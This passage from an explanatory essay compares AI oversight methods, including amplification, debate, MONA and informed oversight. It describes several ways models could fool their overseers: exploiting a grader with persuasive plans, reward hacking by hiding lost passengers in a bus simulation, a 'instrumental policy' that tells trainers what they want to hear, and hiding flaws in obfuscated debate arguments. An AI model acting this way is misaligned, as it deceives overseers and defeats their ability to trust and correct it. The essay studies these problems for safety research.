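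One of the puzzles is like a map of 64 bus stops, each with a sign naming the next stop, where no two signs name the same stop. The model is given all the signs and must predict where a passenger will be after, for example, 40 stops. The hand-written program that played H splits this into two questions: where the passenger will be after 20 stops, and where another 20 will take her from there. Each 20-stop question splits into two 10-stop questions, and so on until the program only has to read a sign. The other puzzles split in similar ways.

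| Puzzle | How the program splits it (simplified) | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a chain of links | Follow half the links, then the other half from there | 7,000 |
| Work out a variable defined by two others | Work out the two others, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
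| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | Find a point nearer the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

None of these methods is efficient if a computer simply follows the steps. A pattern with six blanks, for example, leads to 127 separate questions. The trained model answers immediately. It learned all five puzzles with what Christiano and colleagues called "at worst a modest slowdown" compared with the model trained on correct answers. They hadn't expected it to learn as fast as that model, since amplification is meant for cases where nobody has the correct answers. So an inefficient decomposition produced a fast model, at least on puzzles.

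Iterated amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation for each question. Making an example took between 3 and 10 calls to the model, and as many to the second model that imitated the program. The model then trained on each example about ten times, which spread the computation needed to make the example over those passes. In the earlier illustration, using every example ten times would cut the extra computation from 200 per cent to 20 per cent. A developer with so much data that the model trains on each example only once would lose this saving.

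Christiano and colleagues finished in the same time as ordinary training by making the examples on a separate machine while training continued. In Kokotajlo's terms, their method was roughly as date-competitive as ordinary training but less cost-competitive. If doubling the computation were typical, alignment would take half the total and fail both of Christiano's standards. But the doubling is one rough figure for small puzzles, and it doesn't show whether alignment's share would fall as models grew.

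The method needed much less teaching. The ordinary model learned from tens of millions of correct answers, while the program supplied at most 24,000 decompositions for any puzzle. If people did this work at one example a minute, ten million answers would take someone working 2,000 hours a year more than 80 years, and 24,000 decompositions would take 400 hours. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions, because imitating a person might require a good language model. The saving also disappears if the ordinary model can get its answers from a simulator instead of people.

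Distillation lost some ability, so the model was always less accurate than the amplified system it was learning from. That system was in turn slightly less accurate on each level of question than the model was on the level below. These losses were small enough for the model to keep improving. To help it improve, Christiano and colleagues moved to larger puzzles only when the model reached 85 per cent accuracy. They also used an average of its recent versions to answer subquestions, which seemed to make training steadier.

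The experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is whether people can split up real questions. Christiano and colleagues instead used a program that always split questions correctly, and they acknowledged this limitation. Their starting set of questions also included every subquestion the model would need, whereas the designers of a real system would have to work out what to include. They trained the model by imitation, although they suspected that many important uses would need training by reward.

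Later work has used language models to test a related idea, that several weak teachers together can train a stronger student. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained weak models on problems that people could label, then combined the models' predictions token by token to supervise a stronger one. The stronger model improved on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of problem. As in iterated amplification, the extra model calls are needed only during training. But the weak models all worked on the same problem instead of dividing it up, so the result provides little evidence about decomposition.

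### The price of reliability

Splitting a question into parts also creates more chances to fail. If each call fails 1 per cent of the time and a single failure spoils the answer, an answer that depends on six calls fails nearly 6 per cent of the time. If the next model learns from those answers, the failures can multiply again in every round.

Christiano's proposed remedy, *reliability amplification*, is to have several copies do the same job and check one another. In the simplest version, three copies answer each question and the majority wins. If each copy fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail together is

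3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03 per cent. The price is three times as many calls. With a vote on every part, the answer that depends on six parts fails only 0.18 per cent of the time, so the amplified system is more reliable than a single call was to begin with.

This works only if the copies are already fairly reliable. In the example, if a single call fails more than about 6 per cent of the time, the six-part answer will be less reliable than one call even with voting, and further rounds will make it worse. Below that rate, repeated rounds can in principle reduce the failure rate, as long as distillation doesn't reintroduce failures.

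Voting also increases the compute needed for training. Each example now takes 18 calls instead of 6, so in the earlier illustration training takes seven times as much compute as the rival's instead of three times. If only a tenth of the examples need decomposition, it takes 60 per cent more than the rival's instead of 20 per cent more. In Christiano's fuller version, the copies discuss the question, propose answers and vote on which they approve of. This checking leaves each copy less time to think about the question itself.

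Correlated failures are a more serious problem. If one copy of a model fails on a question, the other copies are likely to fail on it too, just as an argument that corrupts one worker will corrupt her copies.

Even a little correlation between the copies' failures removes much of the benefit of voting. Suppose each copy still fails 1 per cent of the time, but a tenth of those failures come from questions that every copy gets wrong. Voting among three copies then leaves a failure rate of about 0.12 per cent, four times the figure for independent copies. Even a hundred copies couldn't bring it below 0.1 per cent. If every failure were shared, the developer would use three times as much compute and still fail 1 per cent of the time. On questions that each copy gets wrong more often than not, voting raises the failure rate, for example from 60 per cent to 65 per cent with three copies.

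Christiano's answer to shared failures was to limit what each worker sees, but this brings back the loss of ability that comes from working in small pieces. A developer could instead train models in different ways so that they fail on different questions, though this would mean paying to train several models.

Voting also works only if the copies agree on what a good answer is. Suppose there are 99 good bus networks and one disastrous one. If three planners each propose a different network and can't recognise the others' as good, they can't identify the bad one. A talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* described a method that gives only answers that several models might plausibly have produced. When the models have nothing in common, the system gives no answer. That is safer than guessing, but a customer who gets no answer may take the question to a competitor.

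In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have one language model write an answer and others vote on whether it is acceptable. If too few approve, the first model tries again. They use test data to estimate the failure rate and the computation required, then choose the settings that reach a target failure rate with the least computation. The checks run each time the system answers, so every use requires the extra computation.

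Iterated amplification would ideally avoid the need for voting at run time by training the distilled model on answers that have already won a vote. But the distilled model can make new mistakes, which the earlier vote can't catch. If it fails 1 per cent of the time and a hospital or a bank needs a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, the user has to run three copies and take a vote for every answer. An unaligned rival may need the same checks to be as dependable, and they count towards the alignment tax only if it doesn't.

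## Can the model be left to reason in its own way?

Voting can make a distilled model more dependable, but it can't supply an ability that the tree of workers lacks. If the workers can't use French, a model that learns to copy them will translate it badly, however little compute it needs. Proponents of iterated amplification also propose using decomposition to judge the model's work instead of producing it. The model finds an answer however it can, as in end-to-end training, and H and her helpers only split up the job of deciding how good the answer is.

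### Copying an answer or earning a grade

Suppose the city needs a timetable for its 20 bus routes, and each route can start at any of ten times, which allows 10²⁰ timetables. A tree of workers can't try them all, so it builds one in sensible steps, such as fixing the hospital connections first and fitting the other routes around them. A model trained by imitation learns to predict that timetable. The model may have learned what better timetables tend to look like from the records of a thousand other cities, but training discourages it from using this knowledge, because any departure from the workers' timetable counts as an error.

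In approval-based training, the model proposes a timetable and the amplified overseer grades it. The workers check the 190 pairs of routes and add up the results, without having to search the 10²⁰ possibilities. If the model's timetable has better connections than the workers' own, it gets a higher grade, even if no worker could have found it. Training then strengthens whatever process produced that timetable.

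Grading the model's answers works when judging an answer is easier than finding one, which is often but not always true. People who know no French can tell whether an English translation reads well, but not whether it is accurate. If the overseer can't recognise a better answer, grading won't train the model to produce one.

The basis for the grade also matters. In a footnote to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger points out that H could grade each answer by how close it is to the answer she would have given before seeing it. Training on approval would then lead back to HCH, the tree of humans, and the model would be no freer to reason in its own way.

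### What the overseer gives up

Neither imitation nor approval training lets people see how the model reasons. With imitation, though, H and her helpers worked out the target answer themselves, so they know the reasons for it. With approval, they see only a finished proposal and must decide whether it is good or just looks good.

Hubinger compared what the two methods would produce if they ran forever. Imitation leads to HCH, which consists entirely of people. Approval leads to a tree in which people alternate with models, and each model is trained to win the approval of a person who is consulting another model. We can predict what HCH would do by thinking about people and their instructions, but predicting the other tree would require understanding many models, any of which might have learned to exploit its grader. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree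 was safe.

A model that exploits its grader also performs worse than its grades suggest. Its plan for a bus network might earn a high grade because it includes a convincing forecast of passenger numbers. The developer will notice the problem if the network fails in its first week, but if it takes 15 years to fail, approval will wrongly look more competitive than imitation until then.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* compares this problem to a student who is cleverer than the teacher marking the test and learns to write answers that earn high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. One remedy it lists is to train AI assistants with the imperfect grades, use those assistants to produce better grades, and repeat. Approval-based amplification follows the same pattern. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that substantial work of this kind had already been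 done, but still listed it among the open problems.

A developer who gives the model more freedom can narrow the gap with a rival trained end to end, but the overseer will understand less about how the model reached its answer. The main proposals differ in how much freedom they allow and in who decomposes the task.

### Reward models and debates

Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *recursive reward modelling* in 2018. It trains an agent against a reward model that predicts people's judgements, as OpenAI later did with InstructGPT. The method is recursive because people judge the agent with help from other agents trained the same way on smaller jobs. In the bus example, the agent might run a simulated city for ten years. One helper adds up the costs, another reports how each neighbourhood fared, and a person uses both reports to judge the agent's results. Because the agent's reward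 depends on the whole period, it can learn to accept a bad first year if that makes the next nine better.

*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the same year, leaves the decomposition to the models. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human judge decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes what a library does at one of those steps, and the defender cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the program runs on a different version. The judge only has to look up the version number and never reads the rest of the code.

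Christiano didn't count debate as a form of iterated amplification, but he and Irving thought that either both methods would work or neither would.

| Method | Training signal | Who decomposes | Likely limit on capability | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Closeness to the amplified overseer's answer | H, or a model that imitates her | What a tree of people can work out | Producing a good answer for every training example |
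| Approval-based amplification | The amplified overseer's grade for each answer | H and her helpers, when they grade | What the overseer can recognise as good | Grading, and guarding against answers that only look good |
| Recursive reward modelling | A reward model trained on people's judgements of results | People and the agents that help them judge | What people with help can evaluate, including long plans | Training a reward model and running the environment |
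| Debate | The judge's verdict | The debaters | What a model can defend before a judge | Running two debaters and collecting human verdicts |

### Hubinger's verdicts

In 2020, Hubinger assessed each method's training and performance competitiveness mostly by stating the conditions under which it would compete. He thought imitative amplification would probably be competitive to train for tasks that mainly involve thinking, such as general decision-making, if developers found ways for the model to learn more from each example. He didn't expect it to be competitive to train for fine motor control, so a model that learns from language might be a poor choice for driving a bus.

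Approval could make training more efficient, because the model may learn more from a judgement of its own attempt than from a measure of how far it is from someone else's answer. Hubinger wasn't sure, since a powerful language model might give an informative measure of that distance. He also wanted the overseer to check models for deception during training. If approval led to models that were harder to inspect, they might fail the check more often, and training would take more resources.

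Recursive reward modelling also needs people to give feedback but not to demonstrate the task. Its advantage over approval is that it can work out which early actions led to a good result much later. But it has to train one general model for a collection of poorly defined tasks, which is harder than training a model for one task.

Hubinger found it encouraging for debate that programs had learned Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft by playing against themselves. Those programs could play without waiting for a person, but a debate needs a judge. A developer could train another model to predict the judge's verdicts, but Hubinger thought this might cause its own safety and competitiveness problems.

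He judges each method's performance by what it would produce in the limit. Imitative amplification would perform well if people could always break hard tasks into easier ones, but badly if the work needed flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce. The people could be specially trained, so it wouldn't matter if an average person couldn't break the tasks down. Approval-based amplification could do better by producing ideas that nobody would have thought of, or worse by filling the tree with persuasive nonsense. Recursive reward modelling could also find long-term strategies, but its models might compete for control of the final answer, which could make it worse.

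Hubinger bases his case for debate's performance on a mathematical result. Approval and recursive reward modelling can in theory handle the class of problems called NP, where a solution is quick to check, as with a completed sudoku. Debate can in theory handle a much larger class, NEXP, where a written solution may be far too long for anyone to read. This requires *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later arguments. The result also assumes debaters of unlimited ability, and Hubinger warned that the advantage might be very small for real models.

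These verdicts come from one researcher's reasoning about methods that nobody had tried at scale. He expected other things besides freedom to help a model compete. Imitation gives a model the least freedom of the four methods, but he still thought it could compete in much of the work people want AI to do.

### Learning freely and explaining later

Two further proposals in Hubinger's overview are meant to combine the abilities of a free-running model with the safety of imitation. In one, the developer trains a single model both to imitate the amplified overseer and to help H do well at a measured task, then gradually reduces the weight on the task until only imitation remains. The measured results help the model learn faster at first, but the final model should still resemble HCH. This works only if HCH could have produced the same behaviour. If the model learned to build timetables in a way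 that no tree of people could reproduce, the last stage of training would remove the skill.

The other proposal trains two models side by side. An agent learns by reward to run the simulated bus network, with few restrictions on how it does so. A question-answering model learns to tell H what she needs to know to predict the agent's next move. When H can match the agent's performance with the question-answering model's help, the developer discards the agent and keeps the other model.

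This makes training more competitive because the agent can use almost any method a rival uses, but it requires training two models. Hubinger compared the second model's task to ordinary distillation, which was already fairly easy, but the second model has to explain the agent's behaviour to a person as well as copy it. The agent is also a risk while it exists, since a deceptive one might interfere with the second model's training.

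### What debate costs

The NEXP result shows that debate can settle hard questions, but it assumes debaters with unlimited ability, so it doesn't show how much work they would have to do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set limits on the debaters as well as the judge. They ask how much work an honest debater must do to win, and how much of the argument a person must look at.

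Suppose a careful person could check the full argument for an answer in T steps, some of which need human judgement. Model A writes out the whole argument, model B challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, an honest debater can always win with work proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. If each judgement involves a text of length l, the judge's work is proportional to l log T. The number of human judgements is constant, however long the argument is. The table leaves out constant factors and uses logarithms to base 2.

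| Steps in the full argument | Work for an honest debater | Judge's work, as a multiple of l | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | Fixed number |
| 1,000,000 | 20 million | 20 | Fixed number |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 billion | 30 | Fixed number |

This easily meets Christiano's falling-share standard for human labour, because people do the same amount of work even when the argument grows a million times longer. It doesn't meet the standard for computation, because the debaters' work grows slightly faster than the argument. The T log T bound on that work is an upper limit, though, and a real system might need less.

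These figures also use the wrong baseline for judging competitiveness. T is the length of an argument that people could check, but an end-to-end model might reach the same answer without any such argument. For example, a planner that recognises a good timetable immediately may need a million steps to justify it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only if the models can write out reasoning that people could have verified with extensive work. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

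The authors also analysed judgements on which people disagree. In their example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out badly designed studies. It predicts that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If B disputes this, human raters look at that study, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

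The number of ratings then depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If shifting every judgement's probability by one percentage point can move the conclusion's probability by at most K points, the number of ratings is proportional to K². If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the number of ratings grows as fast as T, and the method has no worthwhile savings. This would be a problem for a review in which one misjudged study could decide the result.

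Even a fixed number can be very large. With K equal to 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Nobody would run it that way, and a version that the authors checked with proof software uses different constants. The protocol's guarantee is also modest, since the honest side wins at least 60 per cent of the time. Running 101 independent debates and taking the majority would raise that to about 98 per cent, but would use 101 times the resources. The theorem is good evidence about how the need for human judgement grows, but it is little help in estimating the resources a working system would need.

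In this design, the two models still debate after training when a customer asks a question, although no human takes part. The customer gets A's answer if B finds no flaw in it. Besides the computation used in training, B's checking adds computation to every answer, as voting at run time does. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient protocols that use one model instead of two debaters, which might remove some of the added computation at run time.

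### When nobody can find the flaw

Writing out the full argument gives up much of what made debate attractive. In the software example, the defender would have to document every part of the program in advance. Starting with a summary and expanding only the parts that the opponent disputes would take less work. But a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into parts that nobody can check.

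Suppose the debaters are asked whether a 600-digit number is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test which shows that the number has factors, but neither can find them. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't tell which. Beth Barnes described this *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after it had come up in debates between people.

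In a debate where each claim splits into five subclaims for six levels, an honest opponent who has to guess will find a single hidden flaw once in 15,625 (5⁶) debates. A model trained on these results would learn that lying nearly always works.

*Prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the opponent win without finding the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and how the subclaims depend on one another. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and chooses a subclaim to examine next. She scores only if she correctly predicts the direction of an error. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

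If Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and nobody knows which one it is, Bob can rate each claim 90 per cent likely. He can also say with certainty that at least one is false, so the argument as a whole fails. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know which estimate is wrong either.

For any strategy Alice uses, Bob provably has a reply that keeps her from gaining much by lying and takes a limited amount of extra computation. The formula for that amount includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 128 for two subclaims, 163,840 for five and more than 10 billion for ten. Alice therefore has to split her argument into a few parts at a time. The proof constructs Bob's reply by a procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the right answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find a good reply.

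To win, an honest Alice must know the answers to the subclaims she makes, and her argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. A number ρ measures this effect. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing.

Suppose Alice offers five sound pieces of evidence that a new bus network would shorten journeys, and any three of them are enough to establish her conclusion. Errors would have to affect three pieces to overturn it, so ρ is 5/3. Over six levels, training would need on the order of (5/3)⁶ debates, or about 21, to get a useful signal about lying. Now suppose she argues that no passenger will miss a connection, and splits the timetable into five parts that must all be right. A single error overturns this conclusion, so ρ is 5 and the number of debates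 goes back to 15,625.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the error and corrected it in a July 2026 revision by changing the definition of stability. Barnes had objected that the earlier definition excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step has to be right. The corrected definition can include such arguments, but the timetable example shows that the savings on them may be very small.

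If an argument isn't stable, a dishonest Alice still can't expect to win, but an honest one may lose too. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Without stability, the aligned system performs less competitively because it fails to get credit for true answers that an unaligned rival could simply give. The revised paper suggests having software check mathematical steps and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This would help with proofs, but conclusions that rest on a long chain of human judgements would still be a problem.

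Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes praised the technical work in her comments on the 2025 announcement but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition. Irving agreed and wanted more experiments with people. He also explained that the two debaters must have similar knowledge and ability, because if Alice were much stronger, she could hide things from Bob. The 2026 revision still treats how to train language models this way as the main practical question.

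### Rewarding steps or results

A developer can also control how freely a model reasons by choosing what to reward. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for training AI on steps that people understand. To answer questions about research, for example, one network might turn the question into a search, another pick out relevant passages and a third summarise them. Each would learn from demonstrations or feedback on its own task.

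Stuhlmüller and Byun conceded that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any one measure. A developer can start with the three separate networks, then adjust them all together to raise the final score. The network that picks out passages may then begin to pick ones that help the summariser but mean little to a reader, and the separate parts stop making sense. They acknowledged that end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing, and that nobody knew how to make the structured ones competitive on standard tests.

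But some results, such as a bus network's effect on where people live, appear too slowly to train on. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected process-based training to be most useful for work without quick results, such as long-range forecasts, policy and theoretical research. A rival would have no results to train on for such work either, unless it relied on a quicker measure. The competitive disadvantage of supervising steps should therefore be largest where results are quick and easy to get, and may disappear elsewhere.

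Ought hoped that advanced process-based systems would protect their own structure by rejecting changes that made their parts harder to understand. A commenter doubted that the people running such a system would allow this, given the pressure to improve its results. He thought modular systems were more likely to prevail because they cost less. For example, a company that builds robotic arms could combine a general vision network with a general movement network instead of training one network for each arm. Many companies could share the two general networks and split the cost of training them. This advantage depends on training being more expensive than running the models.

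In one intermediate design, an AI business adviser would learn from decisions that looked good to people when they made them, and use predicted profits only to choose between options that look about equally good. A faulty prediction could then cost the company some money, but it couldn't lead the adviser to choose something that people would have rejected.

DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", applies a similar idea to agents that act over many steps. Ordinary reward training gives an action credit for everything good that follows from it. *MONA* rewards each action separately, by adding its immediate reward, rᴵ, to the overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects, rᴬ:

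reward for an action = rᴵ + rᴬ

Suppose an agent running the simulated bus network stops counting passengers who give up waiting. A month later it cuts some services, the recorded waiting time falls, and it earns 10 points. Ordinary training rewards the change in counting for helping to earn those points, so the agent learns to cheat in two steps. With *MONA*, the change in counting earns nothing immediately, and the overseer might give it −2 because it makes the records worse. The later points don't affect that grade, so the agent has no reason to set up the trick.

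An agent can still deceive the overseer within a single step, for example by giving a false reason for an action. *MONA* accepts this risk because cheating in one step is easier to deal with than cheating spread over many steps.

An agent trained with *MONA* can't learn good long-term strategies whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose the agent runs a nearly empty night bus for a year, after which hospital workers sell their cars and start using it. With ordinary training, the agent can learn this strategy from the later gain in passengers, but with *MONA* it learns the strategy only if the overseer expects something like this and approves of running the bus while it is still nearly empty.

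How much this reduces performance depends on the overseer. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano wrote that maximising approval might be too limiting on its own but acceptable within iterated amplification. The amplified overseer is supposed to be more capable than the model in training, so the model can rely on the overseer's long-term judgement. For example, H can approve the night bus in its first week if her helpers can work out that hospital workers would give up their cars.

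## What if the model knows things that decomposition never brings out?

H and her helpers can judge a plan like the night bus only if they know everything the model knows about it. Otherwise they can't tell a good plan from one that only looks good, and may reward the wrong one. Amplification is therefore a reliable check on the model only if it keeps up with the model's knowledge. This is a second reason to want a competitive method, besides the worry that people won't use an uncompetitive one.

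Here, a model "knows" a fact if its computation depends on that fact in a way that improves its results, whether or not the model has anything like human awareness.

Even a small gap in what an overseer can see can lead them to reward the wrong behaviour. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped it, so they rewarded the failed attempt. A second camera would have shown them the mistake, but an overseer's mistakes are much harder to correct when no extra camera would reveal them.

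### An overseer that knows at least as much

Christiano called this problem *informed oversight*. The Arbital page *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B overseeing a weaker agent A. A takes an action y, and B gives it a reward B(y), B's estimate of the action's true value to B, U(y). If A can't predict where B's estimates will be wrong, it gets the most reward by choosing the action it expects to be best for B. But if it can predict B's errors, it can get more by exploiting them, as the bus planner did with its convincing passenger forecast.

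B can make this kind of mistake even if it is smarter than A overall. In Christiano's original example, a model asked for a new painting might plagiarize an obscure one, and a critic who knows far more about art than the model will still reward the copy if she has never seen the source. The overseer has to know each specific thing the model could use against it.

Christiano tried to state this demand precisely in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Let C be any computation, such as training a network and running it on a new question, and let A now be the question-answering system that oversees C. A's beliefs are the answers it gives. C may not answer questions, so Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if we assume that a chess program is trying to win, we can infer from its moves which lines of play it expects to lose.

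A is *ascription universal* if, for any C, its beliefs are at least as good as any that someone could ascribe to C in such a way. No fixed system could achieve this, because C can be arbitrarily sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets A grow with C, and is mainly interested in cases where A needs to be only slightly more powerful than C. *Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) treats the idea as a formal version of honesty, in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it.

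The comparison between A and C uses a third party, a judge who has to decide which of them to trust. Write E for the judge's expectations, E₁ for A's and E₂ for C's. A dominates C if, for every quantity X and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ]

Suppose X is the number of bus passengers per day next year. The judge learns that A predicts 10,000 and C predicts 12,000. If A dominates C, the judge should expect about 10,000, because A's prediction already reflects any useful information behind C's higher one. If learning C's prediction would move the judge towards 12,000, A's prediction leaves out some useful information.

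The test depends on a judge who can be mistaken. Christiano accepted this because the case for worrying about AI also rests on what people expect to happen. The test has a more awkward consequence for the low-bandwidth overseer, who may look only at inputs from a short list. A person who can use everything she knows won't fully trust a copy of herself that can't use skills that need larger inputs. Limiting the overseer to protect her from attacks therefore makes her fail the test by ordinary human standards.

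Christiano also looked for computations that would be hard to dominate, such as one that predicts what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about them, but only as patterns of atoms. To use this information, an overseer would have to find the rules that connect atoms to people. Christiano hoped HCH could search for such rules and test them against other facts. He thought none of the practical systems he listed, including HCH with tools for inspecting a network, would plausibly be universal without some further mechanism.

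### What Alice says and what she thinks

In 2020 Christiano described the knowledge that an overseer is likely to miss, which he called *inaccessible information*. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict what Alice will say next. The developer can improve the model by comparing its predictions with her actual words. The model may come to represent her thoughts in detail, because they explain her words. But nobody can check an answer to "What is Alice thinking?", and training the model to predict her speech doesn't teach it to answer that question.

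Information can become accessible in two ways. The first is *direct checking*, where people test a claim themselves, using other accessible information if necessary. They can check what Alice does, and they can run experiments to check roughly what she would do under various conditions. Christiano counted a claim as checkable if people could test it even once during training.

The second route is *transfer*. The simplest model that correctly answers questions we can check may also correctly answer questions we can't. A model that predicts the next day's weather by simulating the atmosphere might still work when run for a month. Christiano found this sort of transfer "kind of dicey" and didn't know whether it would make long-term predictions accessible. He thought it unlikely to work for Alice's thoughts, because a model needs extra machinery to put its representation of them into words.

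Anything that neither route reaches, however many times people combine them, is inaccessible. Christiano's examples include these pairs:

| Probably accessible | Probably inaccessible |
|---|---|
| What a financial statement shows | How much money its owner really has |
| What appears on a computer screen | Whether someone has compromised the computer |
| Whether a machine will break tomorrow | Whether one of its parts has damage that is hard to see |
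| How senators will vote | The state of alliances in the senate |
| Whether an argument is convincing | Whether it is correct |

Alex Flint, another alignment researcher, gives an example from physics in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*. He imagines a world that has machine learning but hasn't discovered Newton's laws. People there train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it predicts the planets' positions very accurately. They could navigate by its predictions and still know nothing about gravity. Flint takes the problem as a general argument for understanding how a model works instead of judging it only by its inputs and outputs.

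Christiano worried more about intuitions than about scientific theories, which are usually simple. Like the translator's feel for tone, a programmer's sense that some code will be hard to maintain may rest on years of experience that she can't explain. A model could build up many such intuitions, and its overseer would have little reason to trust them except that they had worked before.

### The answer the trainer wants to hear

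A developer might try to fix this by asking the model about Alice's thoughts and rewarding answers that are plausible and consistent with each other. A model that can only predict speech would fail, but Christiano saw two kinds of model that could pass. One translates what it has learned about Alice into words. The other replaces each question with "What answer will make the person training me happiest?" and answers that. Christiano called the second policy BAD, and also the *instrumental policy*.

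Suppose training uses 1,000 questions. The evaluators know the answers to 900 of them and judge the other 100 by whether the answers sound right. The instrumental policy answers the 900 truthfully, because the evaluators would notice mistakes, and gives believable answers to the other 100. An honest model scores equally well if the truth always sounds believable. If ten of its true answers sound wrong to the evaluators, it scores 990, while the instrumental policy scores 1,000.

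The instrumental policy may also be easier to learn. It needs only one substitution and the ability to predict what evaluators like, whereas the honest model must learn to describe things that nobody has shown it how to describe. A weak model would score worse with the instrumental policy because it would predict evaluators' preferences badly, but a model that predicted them well would have no such disadvantage. The problem therefore gets worse as models become more capable, and tests on today's weaker models could miss it.

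A commenter pointed out that this also makes transfer less useful. Even if a model answers the uncheckable questions honestly, the developer can't tell it apart from one that doesn't, and so has no good reason to rely on its answers.

### A company run on A/B tests

None of this would matter much if people could get what they wanted using accessible information alone. Christiano asked readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B testing, which means trying two versions of something and keeping the one that scores better on a number the company can easily check. The company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, and it would lose its customers' goodwill. It would make no progress in research, become unable to hire, and get into trouble with regulators.

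People with aligned AI could be in the same situation. They can ask which plan will leave the most money in their account next year, but they need to know which plan will leave them in a good position. That depends on which technologies will turn out to be valuable, on political conditions, and on whether someone is manipulating them. Even the bank balance could mislead them, because they can directly check only what the statement shows. A rival could trick them into bad trades by hiding the real costs.

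An unaligned system can use all of this knowledge if it helps with whatever the system is pursuing. Training might, for example, produce a system that maximises its total reward over the next 50 years, because it generalised from maximising reward over 50 minutes. It would benefit from knowing which alliances were about to collapse, and it wouldn't have to explain this knowledge to anyone. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that if people settle for building systems with goals they can check, systems that use inaccessible information to pursue their own long-term goals may outcompete them.

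For people to do well, they need access specifically to how well things are going for them. A model needs only some accessible long-term goal to be dangerous, and almost any goal will do if influence helps to achieve it. Strategy-stealing could therefore fail even when an aligned plan just as good as the unaligned one exists, because people can't recognise it.

Shah was less sure that the knowledge would be the main difficulty. Human reasoning seems to carry over from questions people can check to ones they can't, and he thought it reasonably likely that AI reasoning would do the same. The main danger would then be that a system applied good reasoning to the wrong goal. The problem would be more tractable if he is right, but nobody can confirm that reasoning carries over this way.

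Christiano concluded that amplification or debate probably couldn't be a scalable solution on its own, because sooner or later there would be "some inaccessible knowledge that is never produced by amplification", and the distilled model would never learn it. In the terms of his 2016 work on capability amplification, producing that knowledge is a task that no number of amplification rounds can reach.

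When a commenter asked whether he had become more pessimistic about his proposal, he said he hadn't, about either iterated amplification or alignment overall. He was trying to pin down the hard cases, and he expected them to be hard for other approaches too. He still considered iterated amplification by far the best concrete strategy for researchers to scale up. Even so, the conclusion is a serious concession, because he had wanted a method that would keep working as models became more powerful.

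### Instructions that people can read

About a month later, Christiano proposed a repair called *learning the prior*. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The repair aims to find out what a person would believe if she had learned from all the data a network learns from.

In Barnes's example, a developer wants to identify dog breeds. The labelled photographs show huskies only on snow, while some of the new, unlabelled photographs show them on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the bottom half of the picture mean "husky". This rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs but fails on those with grass. Imitative generalisation rejects the rule by using people's judgement that it is absurd.

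The developer searches for a set of written instructions, Z, that would help a person to label the photographs. One candidate might begin, "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf." The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

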